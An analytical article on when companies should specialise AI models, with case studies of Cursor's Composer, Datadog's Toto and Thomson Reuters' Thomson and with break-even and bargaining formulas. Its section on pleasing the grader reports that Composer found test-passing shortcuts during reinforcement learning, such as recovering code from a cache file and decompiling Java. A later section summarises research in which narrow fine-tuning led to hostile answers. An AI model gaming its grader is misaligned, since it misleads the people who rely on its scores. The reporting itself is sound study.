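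The team trained on each task only once and put more emphasis on hard tasks as the model improved. They updated every weight instead of using LoRA. Even so, each step's changes to the model, which has over a trillion weights, compressed to a few gigabytes. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes small adjustments.

The reward covered more than correct code. To make the model quick on easy tasks without cutting short its work on hard ones, the team subtracted a penalty for effort *x*, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns:

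[(1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = ½ (invented values), the total penalty for the first three units of effort is 2 points, while three more after the ninety-ninth add only 0.3. The model therefore loses far more for unnecessary steps on a one-line fix than for a few more steps in a long job.

Composer 2's average score and its best score over many attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Some researchers argue that such training only makes a model pick more reliably among solutions it could already find, but that would raise only the average score.

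### What the training gained

The technical report gives scores on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' work, and on two public benchmarks. In the table, figures in brackets are those published by each model's developer.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base model) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
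| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi, by 25 points on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages, it beat Kimi by 8.6 points when Kimi ran in Cursor's software, but beat the score Moonshot published for Kimi by only 0.7. Part of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from Kimi working badly with Cursor's tools. The improvement was largest on the tasks most like those in training, as expected from specialisation.

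CursorBench has advantages as a test. Its median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench sets. Its task descriptions are also shorter and vaguer, as real requests often are. But Cursor writes the tasks and runs the models, and even Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's leaderboard. Private tasks can also leak. Cursor later disclosed that an old copy of its code had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size.

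### Composer 2.5 and the models that came after it

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, on the same base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes. The first deals with small mistakes in long jobs. An agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message and still finish the job, so its final score hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor's team inserted a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. They then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint.

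The second change was to use 25 times as many synthetic tasks, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. In one type of task, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it. The program's existing tests were used to grade the result.

By Cursor's own figures, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reports, about 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's additional training. Cursor therefore used nearly six times as much as Moonshot had used on the base model, whereas in the earlier arithmetic of shared bases, adapting a model to one task cost a twentieth as much as the base. The open-weight base still saved Cursor a pretraining run, but very few deployers could specialise a model in this way.

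Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines three tests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at high-effort settings and in their developers' own coding tools. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives the average cost per task as $0.44 for the faster version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 for Opus 4.7. Composer took 6.7 minutes per task, while Claude Code at its maximum setting took more than 17.

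Much of the saving reflects Cursor's prices, which may be above or below what the model costs Cursor to run. The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the faster version costs six times as much.

Composer, the specialised model, scored 63.2% on CursorBench, slightly below Opus 4.7 (64.8%) and GPT-5.5 (64.3%) at their highest settings but above both at their default settings. A customer who wanted the best result regardless of cost would still have chosen a general model, but Composer offered nearly equal quality at about a tenth of the price.

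That advantage didn't last long. On the harder CursorBench 4.0, Cursor lists Composer 2.5 at 27.7% and $0.68 per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer general model and Anthropic's smallest current one, scored 30.9% at its low setting for $0.08, about an eighth of the cost. Dozens of other entries also ranked above Composer. Cursor's specialised model had matched the frontier in May, but Cursor would have had to repeat the work on a newer base to stay there.

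### Training a small model from scratch

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, had a better reason than most to train a model from scratch. Its data consists of measurements over time, such as memory use or website response times, and a base model trained on text helps little with these. Toto 2.0, which the company released with open weights in 2026, forecasts such measurements. It is a foundation model because it can forecast many kinds of measurement, although it only does forecasting.

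*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of a model, with 4 million to 2.5 billion weights. The largest has about one four-hundredth as many weights as Composer. The three largest versions trained on 5.04 trillion data points. About 42.5% of the mix came from Datadog's own systems, and the rest was artificially generated to include trends, sudden jumps and long-running patterns. The researchers used no customer data.

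The software cuts each series into patches of 32 measurements and hides runs of patches, and the model fills in each gap all at once. It predicts nine values for each moment, from a low one that the true figure should exceed 90% of the time to a high one that it should exceed only 10% of the time. For the highest value, a forecast that is 10 units too low adds a penalty of 9 points, and one that is 10 units too high adds 1. The average penalty is lowest when the true figure falls below that value nine times out of ten. An engineer can use the nine values to plan for a bad day as well as an average one.

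Anyone training from scratch also has to choose the model's design, the data mix and dozens of settings, and each trial on a large model takes days. Khwaja and colleagues ran their trials on a model with 10 million weights, where each took a few hours, and used a method that lets the best settings carry over to larger models. The best data mixes in these trials contained no public data, so the researchers left it out. They might not have guessed this without the trials, because the first Toto, a model with 151 million weights introduced in *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025), was trained partly on public datasets.

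The new model with 22 million weights matched its predecessor, which had about seven times as many. On Datadog's own benchmark, the five versions improved with size, and the three largest took the top three places. Those three also led other foundation models on GIFT-Eval, a public set of 97 datasets from fields such as energy, retail and weather. The researchers stress that the base models had never trained on that data, but they picked their settings by performance on GIFT-Eval's validation set, so the benchmark was not entirely new. The same three versions also took the top three places on TIME, a more recent benchmark that is a cleaner test because it was built from fresh data.

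*Toto 2.0*, a blog post by Khwaja, Woo and colleagues with the same title as the paper, acknowledges one weakness. When a forecast runs to 8,192 steps, even the largest version of the model loses some of the pattern. A traditional statistical model fitted to a regular cycle would continue that cycle, so Datadog would do well to keep such models for simple signals.

Bloomberg's finance text overlapped heavily with the training data of general models. Datadog, by contrast, had its own supply of unusual data, could generate more, and needed a model small enough to run constantly on huge numbers of measurements. Few companies that work mainly with documents are in Datadog's position.

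### Losing other skills

Training a model for one job can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. After fine-tuning on 3,000 clauses, the contract assistant might answer every question with a verdict and a reason, even when a lawyer asks for a summary. The target test won't reveal this because every question in it calls for a verdict.

The company can detect forgetting by running the same tests before and after training, including tests of skills outside the target, such as following an unusual instruction, summarising, working in another language and reporting that a document doesn't contain the answer. Cursor tested how Composer 2 handled ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it left the code unchanged when a user only asked a question.

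The usual remedy is to mix general examples into the training data so that the model retains its old skills. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues showed in 2024 that replaying some of the original data during continued pretraining, along with careful changes to the learning rate, could match retraining from scratch on all the data. When Datadog fine-tuned Toto for GIFT-Eval, public data made up only 45% of the training mixture. A deployer rarely has the base model's original data, but general text and sample conversations are easy to find.

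Trainers can also stop earlier, take smaller steps, or add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original ones. Cursor's team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as this penalty. LoRA is a simpler option because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so the company can apply the adapter to contract reviews and switch it off for everything else.

### Learning to please the grader

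Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, which may not be what the trainer wanted. If the contract grader gave a point for each bad clause found and took nothing off for false alarms, the model would learn to flag every clause.

During training, Composer 2 began writing long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at times stopped using any tool except the command line. Composer 2.5 found cleverer shortcuts. When asked to rebuild a deleted function, it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered the function's definition. In another task, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside company's interface. The final code could pass the tests with or without these shortcuts, so nobody could have detected them from the score alone.

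Cursor caught these cases with AI agents that monitored the training. Smaller teams can read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, because successful cheating earns high scores. They should also keep a second measure that isn't used in training, such as lawyers' ratings of fifty reviews a week. If the grader's score keeps rising while the lawyers' ratings stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the grader. The usual fix is to close the loophole, as Cursor did by adding rewards for good behaviour, and then look for the next one.

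### Wrong labels

Wrong labels do more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns to repeat them. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer key penalises the model whenever it answers correctly.

A model with enough capacity can memorise bad labels, so a low training error doesn't show that the labels are good. The company could have a second lawyer mark a random 200 clauses without seeing the first verdicts. Where the two disagree, either someone made a mistake or the policy is unclear. If the policy is unclear, the lawyers need to clarify it before any more training. After that, the company can compare the model's answers with the labels, as Bridgewater did, to find doubtful cases for experts to review.

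### Weaker safety behaviour

A developer's post-training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest with users. Further training can weaken this behaviour even when the deployer doesn't intend it, because a model can lose the skill of refusing, like other skills, if the new data never requires it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a 2023 paper, found that models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless sets of instructions, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data.

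Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class, so it apparently depended on the intent behind the examples as well as the code itself.

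Few companies would choose the data used in that experiment, and the questions were picked to bring out the problem, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary fine-tuning. The result is still another reason to check training data for bad conduct as well as wrong answers. For example, a model trained on sales transcripts in which staff mislead customers could learn to deceive people in other tasks too.

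The deployer should run a set of safety tests on the base model and again after every round of training. The base developer's published safety results describe only the model before the deployer changed it. If refusals have weakened, the deployer can add examples of appropriate refusals to the training mix, along with harmless requests that merely sound alarming, so that the model doesn't start refusing those. Separate filters on requests and answers are also useful, because fine-tuning doesn't change them.

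## Calculating when a specialised model pays for itself

A company pays for data labelling, training and testing before its specialised model does any useful work. It recovers that money a little with each task, through cheaper answers and fewer mistakes, so the model must handle enough tasks to cover the initial cost.

Suppose that a general model costs *c_g* per task and gets a share *e_g* of tasks wrong, and that each error costs *v*. Over *N* tasks, the company spends *N*(*c_g* + *v* · *e_g*). A specialised model requires an outlay *F* and then costs *c_s* per task, with an error rate of *e_s*, for a total of *F* + *N*(*c_s* + *v* · *e_s*). The two totals are equal when

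*N* = *F* / (*c_g* − *c_s* + *v* · *d*),

where *d* = *e_g* − *e_s* is the cut in the error rate. The bottom of the fraction is the saving per task. If it is zero or negative, the specialised model never pays for itself.

For example, the company with the contract assistant might spend $60,000 on a small model that marks clauses. The model costs 0.1 cents per clause instead of 2 cents and gets 3% of clauses wrong instead of 5%, and each mistake costs $5. (These figures are invented.) The company then saves 1.9 cents per clause on inference and 10 cents on mistakes, so

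*N* = 60,000 / (0.019 + 0.10) ≈ 504,000 clauses.

At 100,000 clauses a month, the small model pays for itself in about five months. If cheaper inference were the only saving, it would take 3.2 million clauses, or more than two and a half years. If the small model made mistakes on 0.5% more clauses than the general one, each clause would cost the company 0.6 cents extra, and the model would never pay for itself at any volume.

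### Estimating each term

The outlay *F* includes experts' time, engineers' time, computing power and failed training runs. If lawyers charge $120 an hour and take 250 hours to label 3,000 clauses, the labelling costs $30,000. The company should leave out money it has already spent, because it can't get that back whatever it decides. It should also leave out any cost it would incur with the general model, such as the cost of a test set.

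The company can estimate *c_g* by running a few hundred logged tasks through the cheapest general model that meets its standard and dividing the bill by the number of completed tasks. The price per token is a poor substitute because the number of tokens per task keeps changing. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters CTO Joel Hron on the DeepJudge Deal* (2026), Hron observes that older models usually get cheaper while more elaborate agent programs increase token use.

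The specialised model's running cost per clause, *c_s*, depends on how many clauses it processes. If a server costs $3,000 a month and processes 3 million clauses in that time, each clause costs 0.1 cents. If it processes only 100,000, each costs 3 cents, which is more than the general model costs in this example. A company with few clauses to process can avoid this by using a shared server and paying by the token.

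An error costs much less if someone catches it. If staff catch 90% of errors and spend $2 of their time on each, and the rest cost the company $32 on average, then *v* is 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $32 = $5. The $32 is usually the least reliable number, because the worst errors are rare.

The company estimates the cut in errors, *d*, by testing both models on the same held-out tasks, and the estimate is often uncertain. With 1,000 clauses for each model and error rates of 5% and 3%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points. Within two standard errors, *d* could be as low as roughly 0.25 points, which gives a break-even volume of 1.9 million clauses, or as high as 3.75 points, which gives 290,000. The company should consider both volumes before it commits the money.

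### What Thomson Reuters spent

Thomson Reuters has published unusually full figures for its own model, Thomson, which it launched in August 2026. In the model's technical report, *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how they trained two open-weight Qwen models further on legal, tax and news material. The larger has 397 billion weights. The work took three months from the first experiments with that larger model, and the team had at most 368 Nvidia B200 processors at any time.

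The final training run for Thomson, Thomson Reuters' own language model, lasted three weeks and is estimated to have cost less than $450,000 in computing power. The whole programme cost about $40 million, including staff, computing power, payments to experts and outside partners. It took two years, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), and Lorica puts the core team at roughly 30 scientists and engineers. The final run therefore accounted for about 1% of the spending.

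Much of the other work was legal labour. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes senior lawyers working full-time for months on marking criteria for difficult research questions. A question might need an answer with fifteen components, while a plausible answer contains only nine. Other qualified lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. Kardos-Nyheim, who leads the research team, concludes that data and expertise limit such projects more than computing power does.

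Another company might have to spend more than $40 million to do the same. Thomson Reuters already owned a huge archive, including the legal service Westlaw, and has so far used less than 10% of its content for continued pretraining. In 2024 it also bought Safe Sign, the startup that became its research team. Chen and colleagues don't list the purchase price among the costs.

### How many documents would repay it

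Suppose that a general model costs 10 cents per document and that Thomson costs 13.8 times less, or about 0.72 cents. The 10 cents is invented, and the ratio comes from Bridgewater's document filters, not from Thomson. If the two models make equally many errors, each document saves 9.28 cents. The final run then pays for itself after

450,000 / 0.0928 ≈ 4.9 million documents,

and the whole programme after 431 million.

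The right figure depends on the decision. Before the programme began, the company had to justify the full $40 million. Chen and colleagues say that most of the money went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, so a decision about the next version should count only the additional cost. This cost would be more than $450,000, because the next version also needs experiments, engineers and lawyers. If the programme spent the $40 million evenly over two years, three months cost $5 million, which would take about 54 million documents to recover.

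These volumes are large even for a publisher with many customers. Thomson Reuters says Tabular Analysis, the first feature to use its Thomson model, can review up to 10,000 documents against up to 100 questions at once. Recovering $40 million would take about 43,000 reviews of that size. The formula should also include only the work Thomson does, which is 5% to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. Including all of CoCounsel's work would overstate the saving by ten to twenty times.

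Leaving out the cost of errors is reasonable for some of this work, such as document processing, where Thomson scored 79.7% on tests and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. But on tests of understanding contracts, Thomson scored 71.0% and Opus 74.4%. If that 3.4-point gap also appeared in customers' contracts, extra mistakes costing more than $2.73 each on average would wipe out the 9.28 cents saved on inference.

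Comparing against a cheaper general model can change the answer even more. Hedge Fund Alpha attributes Bridgewater's 13.8-fold saving to its model being far smaller than the frontier models it beat. A company could get much of that saving by running a small open-weight model without training it. Thomson and its Qwen base are the same size, and Chen and colleagues used the same public prices to estimate what both cost to run, so Thomson saves nothing on inference compared with Qwen and has to pay for itself through better answers. It scored 5.6 points higher than Qwen on document processing. If each mistake costs $1, that improvement is worth 5.6 cents per document, and the break-even volumes become 8 million documents for the final run and 714 million for the programme.

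### When general models get cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that the general model's price stays at 10 cents. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of a given capability falls. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how the cost of reaching the same score changed over time, using the models with the best scores for their price.

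If a specialised model starts out *R* times cheaper than a general one, and the price of equal capability falls by a factor of *g* each year while the specialised model's cost stays the same, the advantage lasts

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

A 13.8-fold advantage lasts about 20 months if prices fall fivefold each year and about 14 months if they fall tenfold. The table applies the formula to the rates that Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

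| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | How long a 13.8-fold advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 19 months |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 13 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 20 months |

The interval for software is wide enough to include rising prices. How fast prices fall also depends on how capable a model the task needs. On the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, which would end a 13.8-fold advantage in nine months. The price of achieving the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold a year, so the same advantage would last about five years. But models at that level are already cheap, so replacing them saves less money.

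*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses a lower rate of 3.22-fold a year, which is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for open-weight models on the science questions after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The paper also cites an earlier study that found prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates to counting tokens, covering a later period and including many more models. A deployer renting a general model should use the full fall in price, since it benefits from cheaper hardware and stronger competition as well as better algorithms.

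To get the lower price, a deployer usually has to move to a newer model and test it first, because developers of closed models rarely change the price of a model they have already released. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. The deployer also saves only if it stays at the same level of capability. The cost of running the best model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, so a company that always moves to the best model may see its bill grow.

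Falling prices put a ceiling on what a specialised model can ever save. If a company processes *n* documents a year, its total saving on inference by the time prices meet is

*n* · [(*c_g* − *c_s*) / ln *g* − *c_s* · *T*].

With the prices used for Thomson, the part in brackets is 4.6 cents if the yearly fall is fivefold and 3.2 cents if it is tenfold. The company has to recover its outlay from that amount, however long it keeps the model.

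| Outlay | Documents needed in total if prices stay the same | Documents needed per year if prices fall fivefold a year | Documents needed per year if prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 (final run) | 4.9 million | 9.8 million | 14 million |
| $5 million (three months) | 54 million | 109 million | 156 million |
| $40 million (whole programme) | 431 million | 873 million | 1.25 billion |

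A company that processes 5 million documents a year would never recover the $450,000 through cheaper inference, although it would expect to do so within a year if it ignored falling prices.

### What makes the advantage last longer or end sooner

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of running both models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given computation falls by 30% a year. If the specialised model's running cost falls at that rate too, its 13.8-fold advantage lasts about 25 months instead of 20, or 16 instead of 14. A company that has bought its own servers doesn't get this benefit until it replaces them.

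A lead in accuracy gives much better protection. Even a free general model would be the worse choice if its extra mistakes cost more than running the specialised model, that is, if

*v* · *d* > *c_s*.

With a 6.5-point accuracy lead and a running cost of 0.72 cents, Bridgewater's specialised model is worth using even if the general model is free, provided a mistake costs more than about 11 cents. Falling prices alone could not make such a model obsolete; a general model would have to become more accurate at the same task.

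It is harder for a general model to match a specialised one if the right answers are private. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They think it unlikely that a foundation model's developer would have enough pictures to label every firm's products correctly. They also expected specialised models to survive because rising training costs would slow progress in foundation models, but general language models have kept improving quickly since then. *Small but mighty* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a Financial Times article, reports that new general models have often overtaken models specialised in a whole profession, but that training on one firm's own work may give a more lasting advantage.

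Retraining on a newer base model can restore a lost lead. Thomson's team has changed its base model many times, and C3 AI, which trains a model to write code for its own platform, has repeated its process on five generations of open-weight models. But each new version costs money, and the savings on a fixed task shrink as prices fall. After 20 months of prices falling fivefold a year, the general model in the Thomson example costs 0.72 cents per document. A new specialised model that was again 13.8 times cheaper would save 0.67 cents per document, so a $450,000 training run would need 67 million documents to pay for itself instead of 4.9 million. Retraining makes more sense if it improves accuracy or lets the model take on harder, more expensive work.

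The advantage can also end much sooner than the formula predicts. Cursor's Composer 2.5 cost 9.4 times less per task than Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. The formula predicts that this lead would last about 17 months if prices fell fivefold a year, or 12 months if they fell tenfold. But Claude Haiku 5.5 overtook Composer on both score and cost within seven months. The two comparisons used different tests, so they don't give an exact rate, but Cursor had far less than a year to benefit from its lower running cost.

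A change in the task, such as a rewritten liability policy, has a similar effect, because *d* can turn negative until someone retrains the model. A retraining system planned in advance, with saved data and automatic tests, shortens that period, and its cost belongs in *F*.

### The same calculation for computer chips

Chip buyers have long faced a similar choice. A universal processor can run any program, while a specialised one does fewer things much faster but costs a lot to design. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare one specialised chip with a series of universal chips that cost the same in total and keep improving. If *P_s* is the specialised chip's performance, *P_u* the first universal chip's, and *r* the rate at which universal chips improve, the specialised chip is the better choice when

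*P_s* / *P_u* ≥ (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*).

Here *T* is how long the buyer must use the specialised chip for the two options to cost the same. *T* is longer when fewer buyers share the design cost, which Thompson and Spanuth put at $30 million. They assume that each chip costs $50 to manufacture and that buyers normally replace a universal chip every four years.

The calculation depends heavily on how fast universal chips improve. Their performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013.

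| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The figures for slow improvement assume that buyers keep their chips for an unrealistically long time. If only 27,000 specialised chips share the design cost, each buyer would have to use one for about 46 years before it cost no more than the universal ones. Real buyers would replace it long before then, so the true break-even volume must be higher. Slower improvement in universal chips still lowers the break-even volume, because it leaves more time to recover the fixed design cost.

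General AI models are gaining performance per dollar much faster than universal chips ever did. A fivefold yearly fall in price is a 400% yearly gain, compared with 48% for chips at their fastest. On this reasoning, few companies should specialise a model for cheaper inference alone while prices fall at that rate, but many more should if the fall slows. Other differences make specialising a model easier to justify than specialising a chip. Fine-tuning can cost thousands of dollars rather than tens of millions, and a company can retrain a model but can't redesign a chip it has already bought.

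Switching costs also differ between chips and models. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting software for a specialised chip costs about $11 per line, or around $500 million for a program as large as Microsoft Office, which discourages buyers from switching in either direction. Moving a contract assistant between models mostly means revising instructions and repeating tests, so a company can use a specialised model while it is cheaper and drop it afterwards.

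### Computer vision at work

Svanberg and colleagues asked when a company should use a computer vision system instead of people for tasks such as inspecting products. Their "minimum viable scale" is the amount of work at which the system costs the same per task as a person. Each system they considered is a foundation model that the company adapts.

In the study's example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, but a full system costs $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, the total is about $2.9 million, before any spending on data or computing power. A bakery would need about 220 bakers at those wages to justify the system.

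Maintenance accounts for almost two-fifths of that total, so a company that counts only the initial training of a specialised model could badly underestimate *F*. The study's results also changed little with the price of computing power and more with the costs of engineering and data and the accuracy required. Thomson's costs have the same pattern.

Svanberg and colleagues estimated that US companies could profitably automate vision tasks that accounted for only 23% of the wages they paid for such work. If one system could serve every company in the country, the share would rise to 88%. Sharing is difficult because a provider has to find customers, and companies may not want to hand over their data. No single law firm is likely to have 431 million documents to review, but a publisher like Thomson Reuters can spread the cost of one model over thousands of firms.

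The study also implies that accuracy gets expensive quickly. By its equation, halving a vision system's error rate takes about 320 times as many training examples, although the equation is less certain for accuracies above 95%. A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that companies should often automate only part of the work and leave the rest to people. It estimates that a single company could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of pay. A company specialising a language model may likewise do better to send doubtful clauses to a lawyer than to pay for the last few points of accuracy.

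A specialised language model differs from a vision system mainly in what it replaces. Svanberg and colleagues could reasonably give a vision system five years to pay for itself because it replaces labour, and wages don't fall fivefold a year. A specialised language model usually competes with a general one whose price is falling, so five years would be far too generous unless its main benefit is fewer mistakes. Data is also less of an obstacle for language models, because Svanberg and colleagues note that companies often have plenty of text already and that language skills transfer between settings better than image skills. Both factors make specialising a language model cheaper, but easier transfer also makes the general model harder to beat.

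### Choosing by volume, error cost and stability

In the table below, volume is high if the number of tasks in a year exceeds the break-even number *N*. If most of the saving comes from cheaper inference, the threshold is about three times *N*. Error cost is high if *v* · *d* is larger than the saving on inference. A task is stable if its right answers are unlikely to change before the model pays for itself.

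| Volume | Error cost | Task | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Stable or changing | A cheap general model with good instructions |
| Low | High | Stable or changing | The most accurate general model, with an expert checking its answers |
| High | Low | Stable | A small open-weight model, with further training only if that model isn't good enough |
| High | Low | Changing | The cheapest general model that passes the company's tests, reviewed every few months |
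| High | High | Stable | A specialised model, if it makes fewer errors on held-out tasks |
| High | High | Changing | A general model with retrieval, and a specialised model only for steps that stay the same |

The contract assistant marks 1.2 million clauses a year, and specialising it breaks even at about 504,000, with most of the saving coming from fewer mistakes. If the policy is stable, the company should specialise. But if the true reduction in errors is at the low end of its range, the break-even volume rises to 1.9 million clauses, more than the assistant marks in a year. The company could label a few hundred clauses, train a trial version and test it on a larger set before paying for the rest of the labels.

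## Building on a model that another company controls

A deployer can recover the cost of specialising a model only if it can keep using the model. When another company controls the base model, that company can raise the price, retire the model or stop supplying it. The deployer therefore needs to estimate how much of the gain from its own work it will keep, and what it would lose by switching to another model.

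### How two companies split the revenue

In the game that Laufer and colleagues describe, the two companies agree on the developer's share of the revenue, δ, before either invests. The developer then brings the technology to performance α₀ at a cost of φ₀(α₀), and the deployer raises that to α₁ in its own field at a cost of φ₁(α₁; α₀). If the finished product earns *r*(α₁), the developer's profit is

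*U_G* = δ · *r*(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

and the deployer's is

*U_D* = (1 − δ) · *r*(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀).

The example given earlier, in which performance rises from 21 to 25 and an 80% share splits the revenue into 20 and 5, leaves out the costs. Suppose that each side's cost rises with the square of the performance it adds, which is a case that Laufer and colleagues solve in detail. Performances of 21 and 25 are then the best choices if φ₀ is about 0.019α₀² and φ₁ is 0.025(α₁ − α₀)². The developer spends 8.4 and the deployer 0.4. With the same costs, other splits would give these results:

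| Developer's share | Final performance | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 21.2 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| 55% | 23.4 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 25.0 | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 26.3 | 13.1 | 0 |

A deployer that could dictate the terms would still give the developer a 19% share, because a developer with no share would invest nothing. Given the same power, the developer in this example would keep everything, because it can improve the technology at lower cost than the deployer can. If the deployer had the lower costs, the developer would leave the deployer a share.

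The deployer earns something because it can refuse a deal, which in the basic game would leave both sides with zero. One standard prediction, the Nash bargaining solution, is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would earn without a deal. Here it gives the developer about 55%. If the deployer could earn 6 by using another supplier, the developer's share would fall to about 42% under the same rule.

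A sole deployer that walks away keeps the technology off the market entirely, while one of many deployers removes it only from its own field. Laufer and colleagues also consider a version in which every deployer gets the same terms, which is closer to a published price list. One small customer's departure would hardly change those terms, so its main protection is having an alternative.

### Who improves the model and who resells it

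Laufer and colleagues sort deployers with two questions about the unimproved base model. Would the deployer's share of the revenue cover its fixed costs, such as sales staff and legal approval? And would a first small improvement add more to that share than it costs? In symbols, the conditions are

*r*(α₀) > φ₁(α₀; α₀) / (1 − δ) and *r*′(α₀) > φ₁′(α₀; α₀) / (1 − δ),

where the prime marks the effect of a small increase in performance.

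| Unimproved product covers fixed costs | First improvement pays | What the deployer does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes: improves the product and sells it |
| Yes | No | Free-rides: sells the product unchanged |
| No | Yes | Contributes if some larger investment would be profitable, otherwise abstains |
| No | No | Abstains: stays out of the market |

A deployer that keeps a share 1 − δ of the revenue will make an improvement only if it brings in at least 1/(1 − δ) times what it costs. That is five times the cost if the deployer keeps 20% of the revenue, and ten times if it keeps 10%. A developer that demands too large a share can therefore turn contributors into free-riders, and free-riders into abstainers.

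Developers usually charge by the token instead of taking a share of revenue, but a higher token price discourages adaptation in much the same way. A bigger difference is that the two sides in the game settle their terms before anyone invests and keep to them, while a real developer can change its prices after a deployer has spent months adapting the model. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is worse when it is expensive for the deployer to leave.

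### How experience makes leaving expensive

Xu and colleagues add a second period in which a rival developer arrives. In the first period, the original developer sets a fee for each use of its model and decides how open to make the model. Openness here covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and permissive licence terms. The deployer then adapts the model, and its staff learn how the model behaves.

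If η₁ is the original model's openness, reaching quality *Q*₁ in the first period costs the deployer *cQ*₁²/(1 + η₁). In the second period, its cost depends on which model it uses:

staying: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + η₂)]

switching: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η_e)]

Here η₂ and η_e are the two models' openness in that period. The number *k* measures how much past use cuts the cost of adapting the same model again. Past openness helps the rival, because published tools and methods often work with its model too. By the second period, both developers charge the same low fee and are fully open, so the deployer stays if

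*kQ*₁ ≥ η₁.

A deployer will stay with the original developer only if the deployer's private experience with the model is worth at least as much as the public knowledge that makes switching easier. The developer can therefore keep its customer by publishing less, or by charging less at first so that the deployer uses the model more and gains more experience with it.

That leaves three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, the developer charges a high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to retain the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee, which builds up so much experience that it can be fairly open and still retain the deployer.

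The table works through one of the paper's numerical examples, in which each use earns the deployer 5, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, *c* is 1 and the maximum openness is 1.5.

| Strategy | Strength of learning (*k*) | First fee | First openness | Quality, first then second period | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1, 14.1 | 7.8 |
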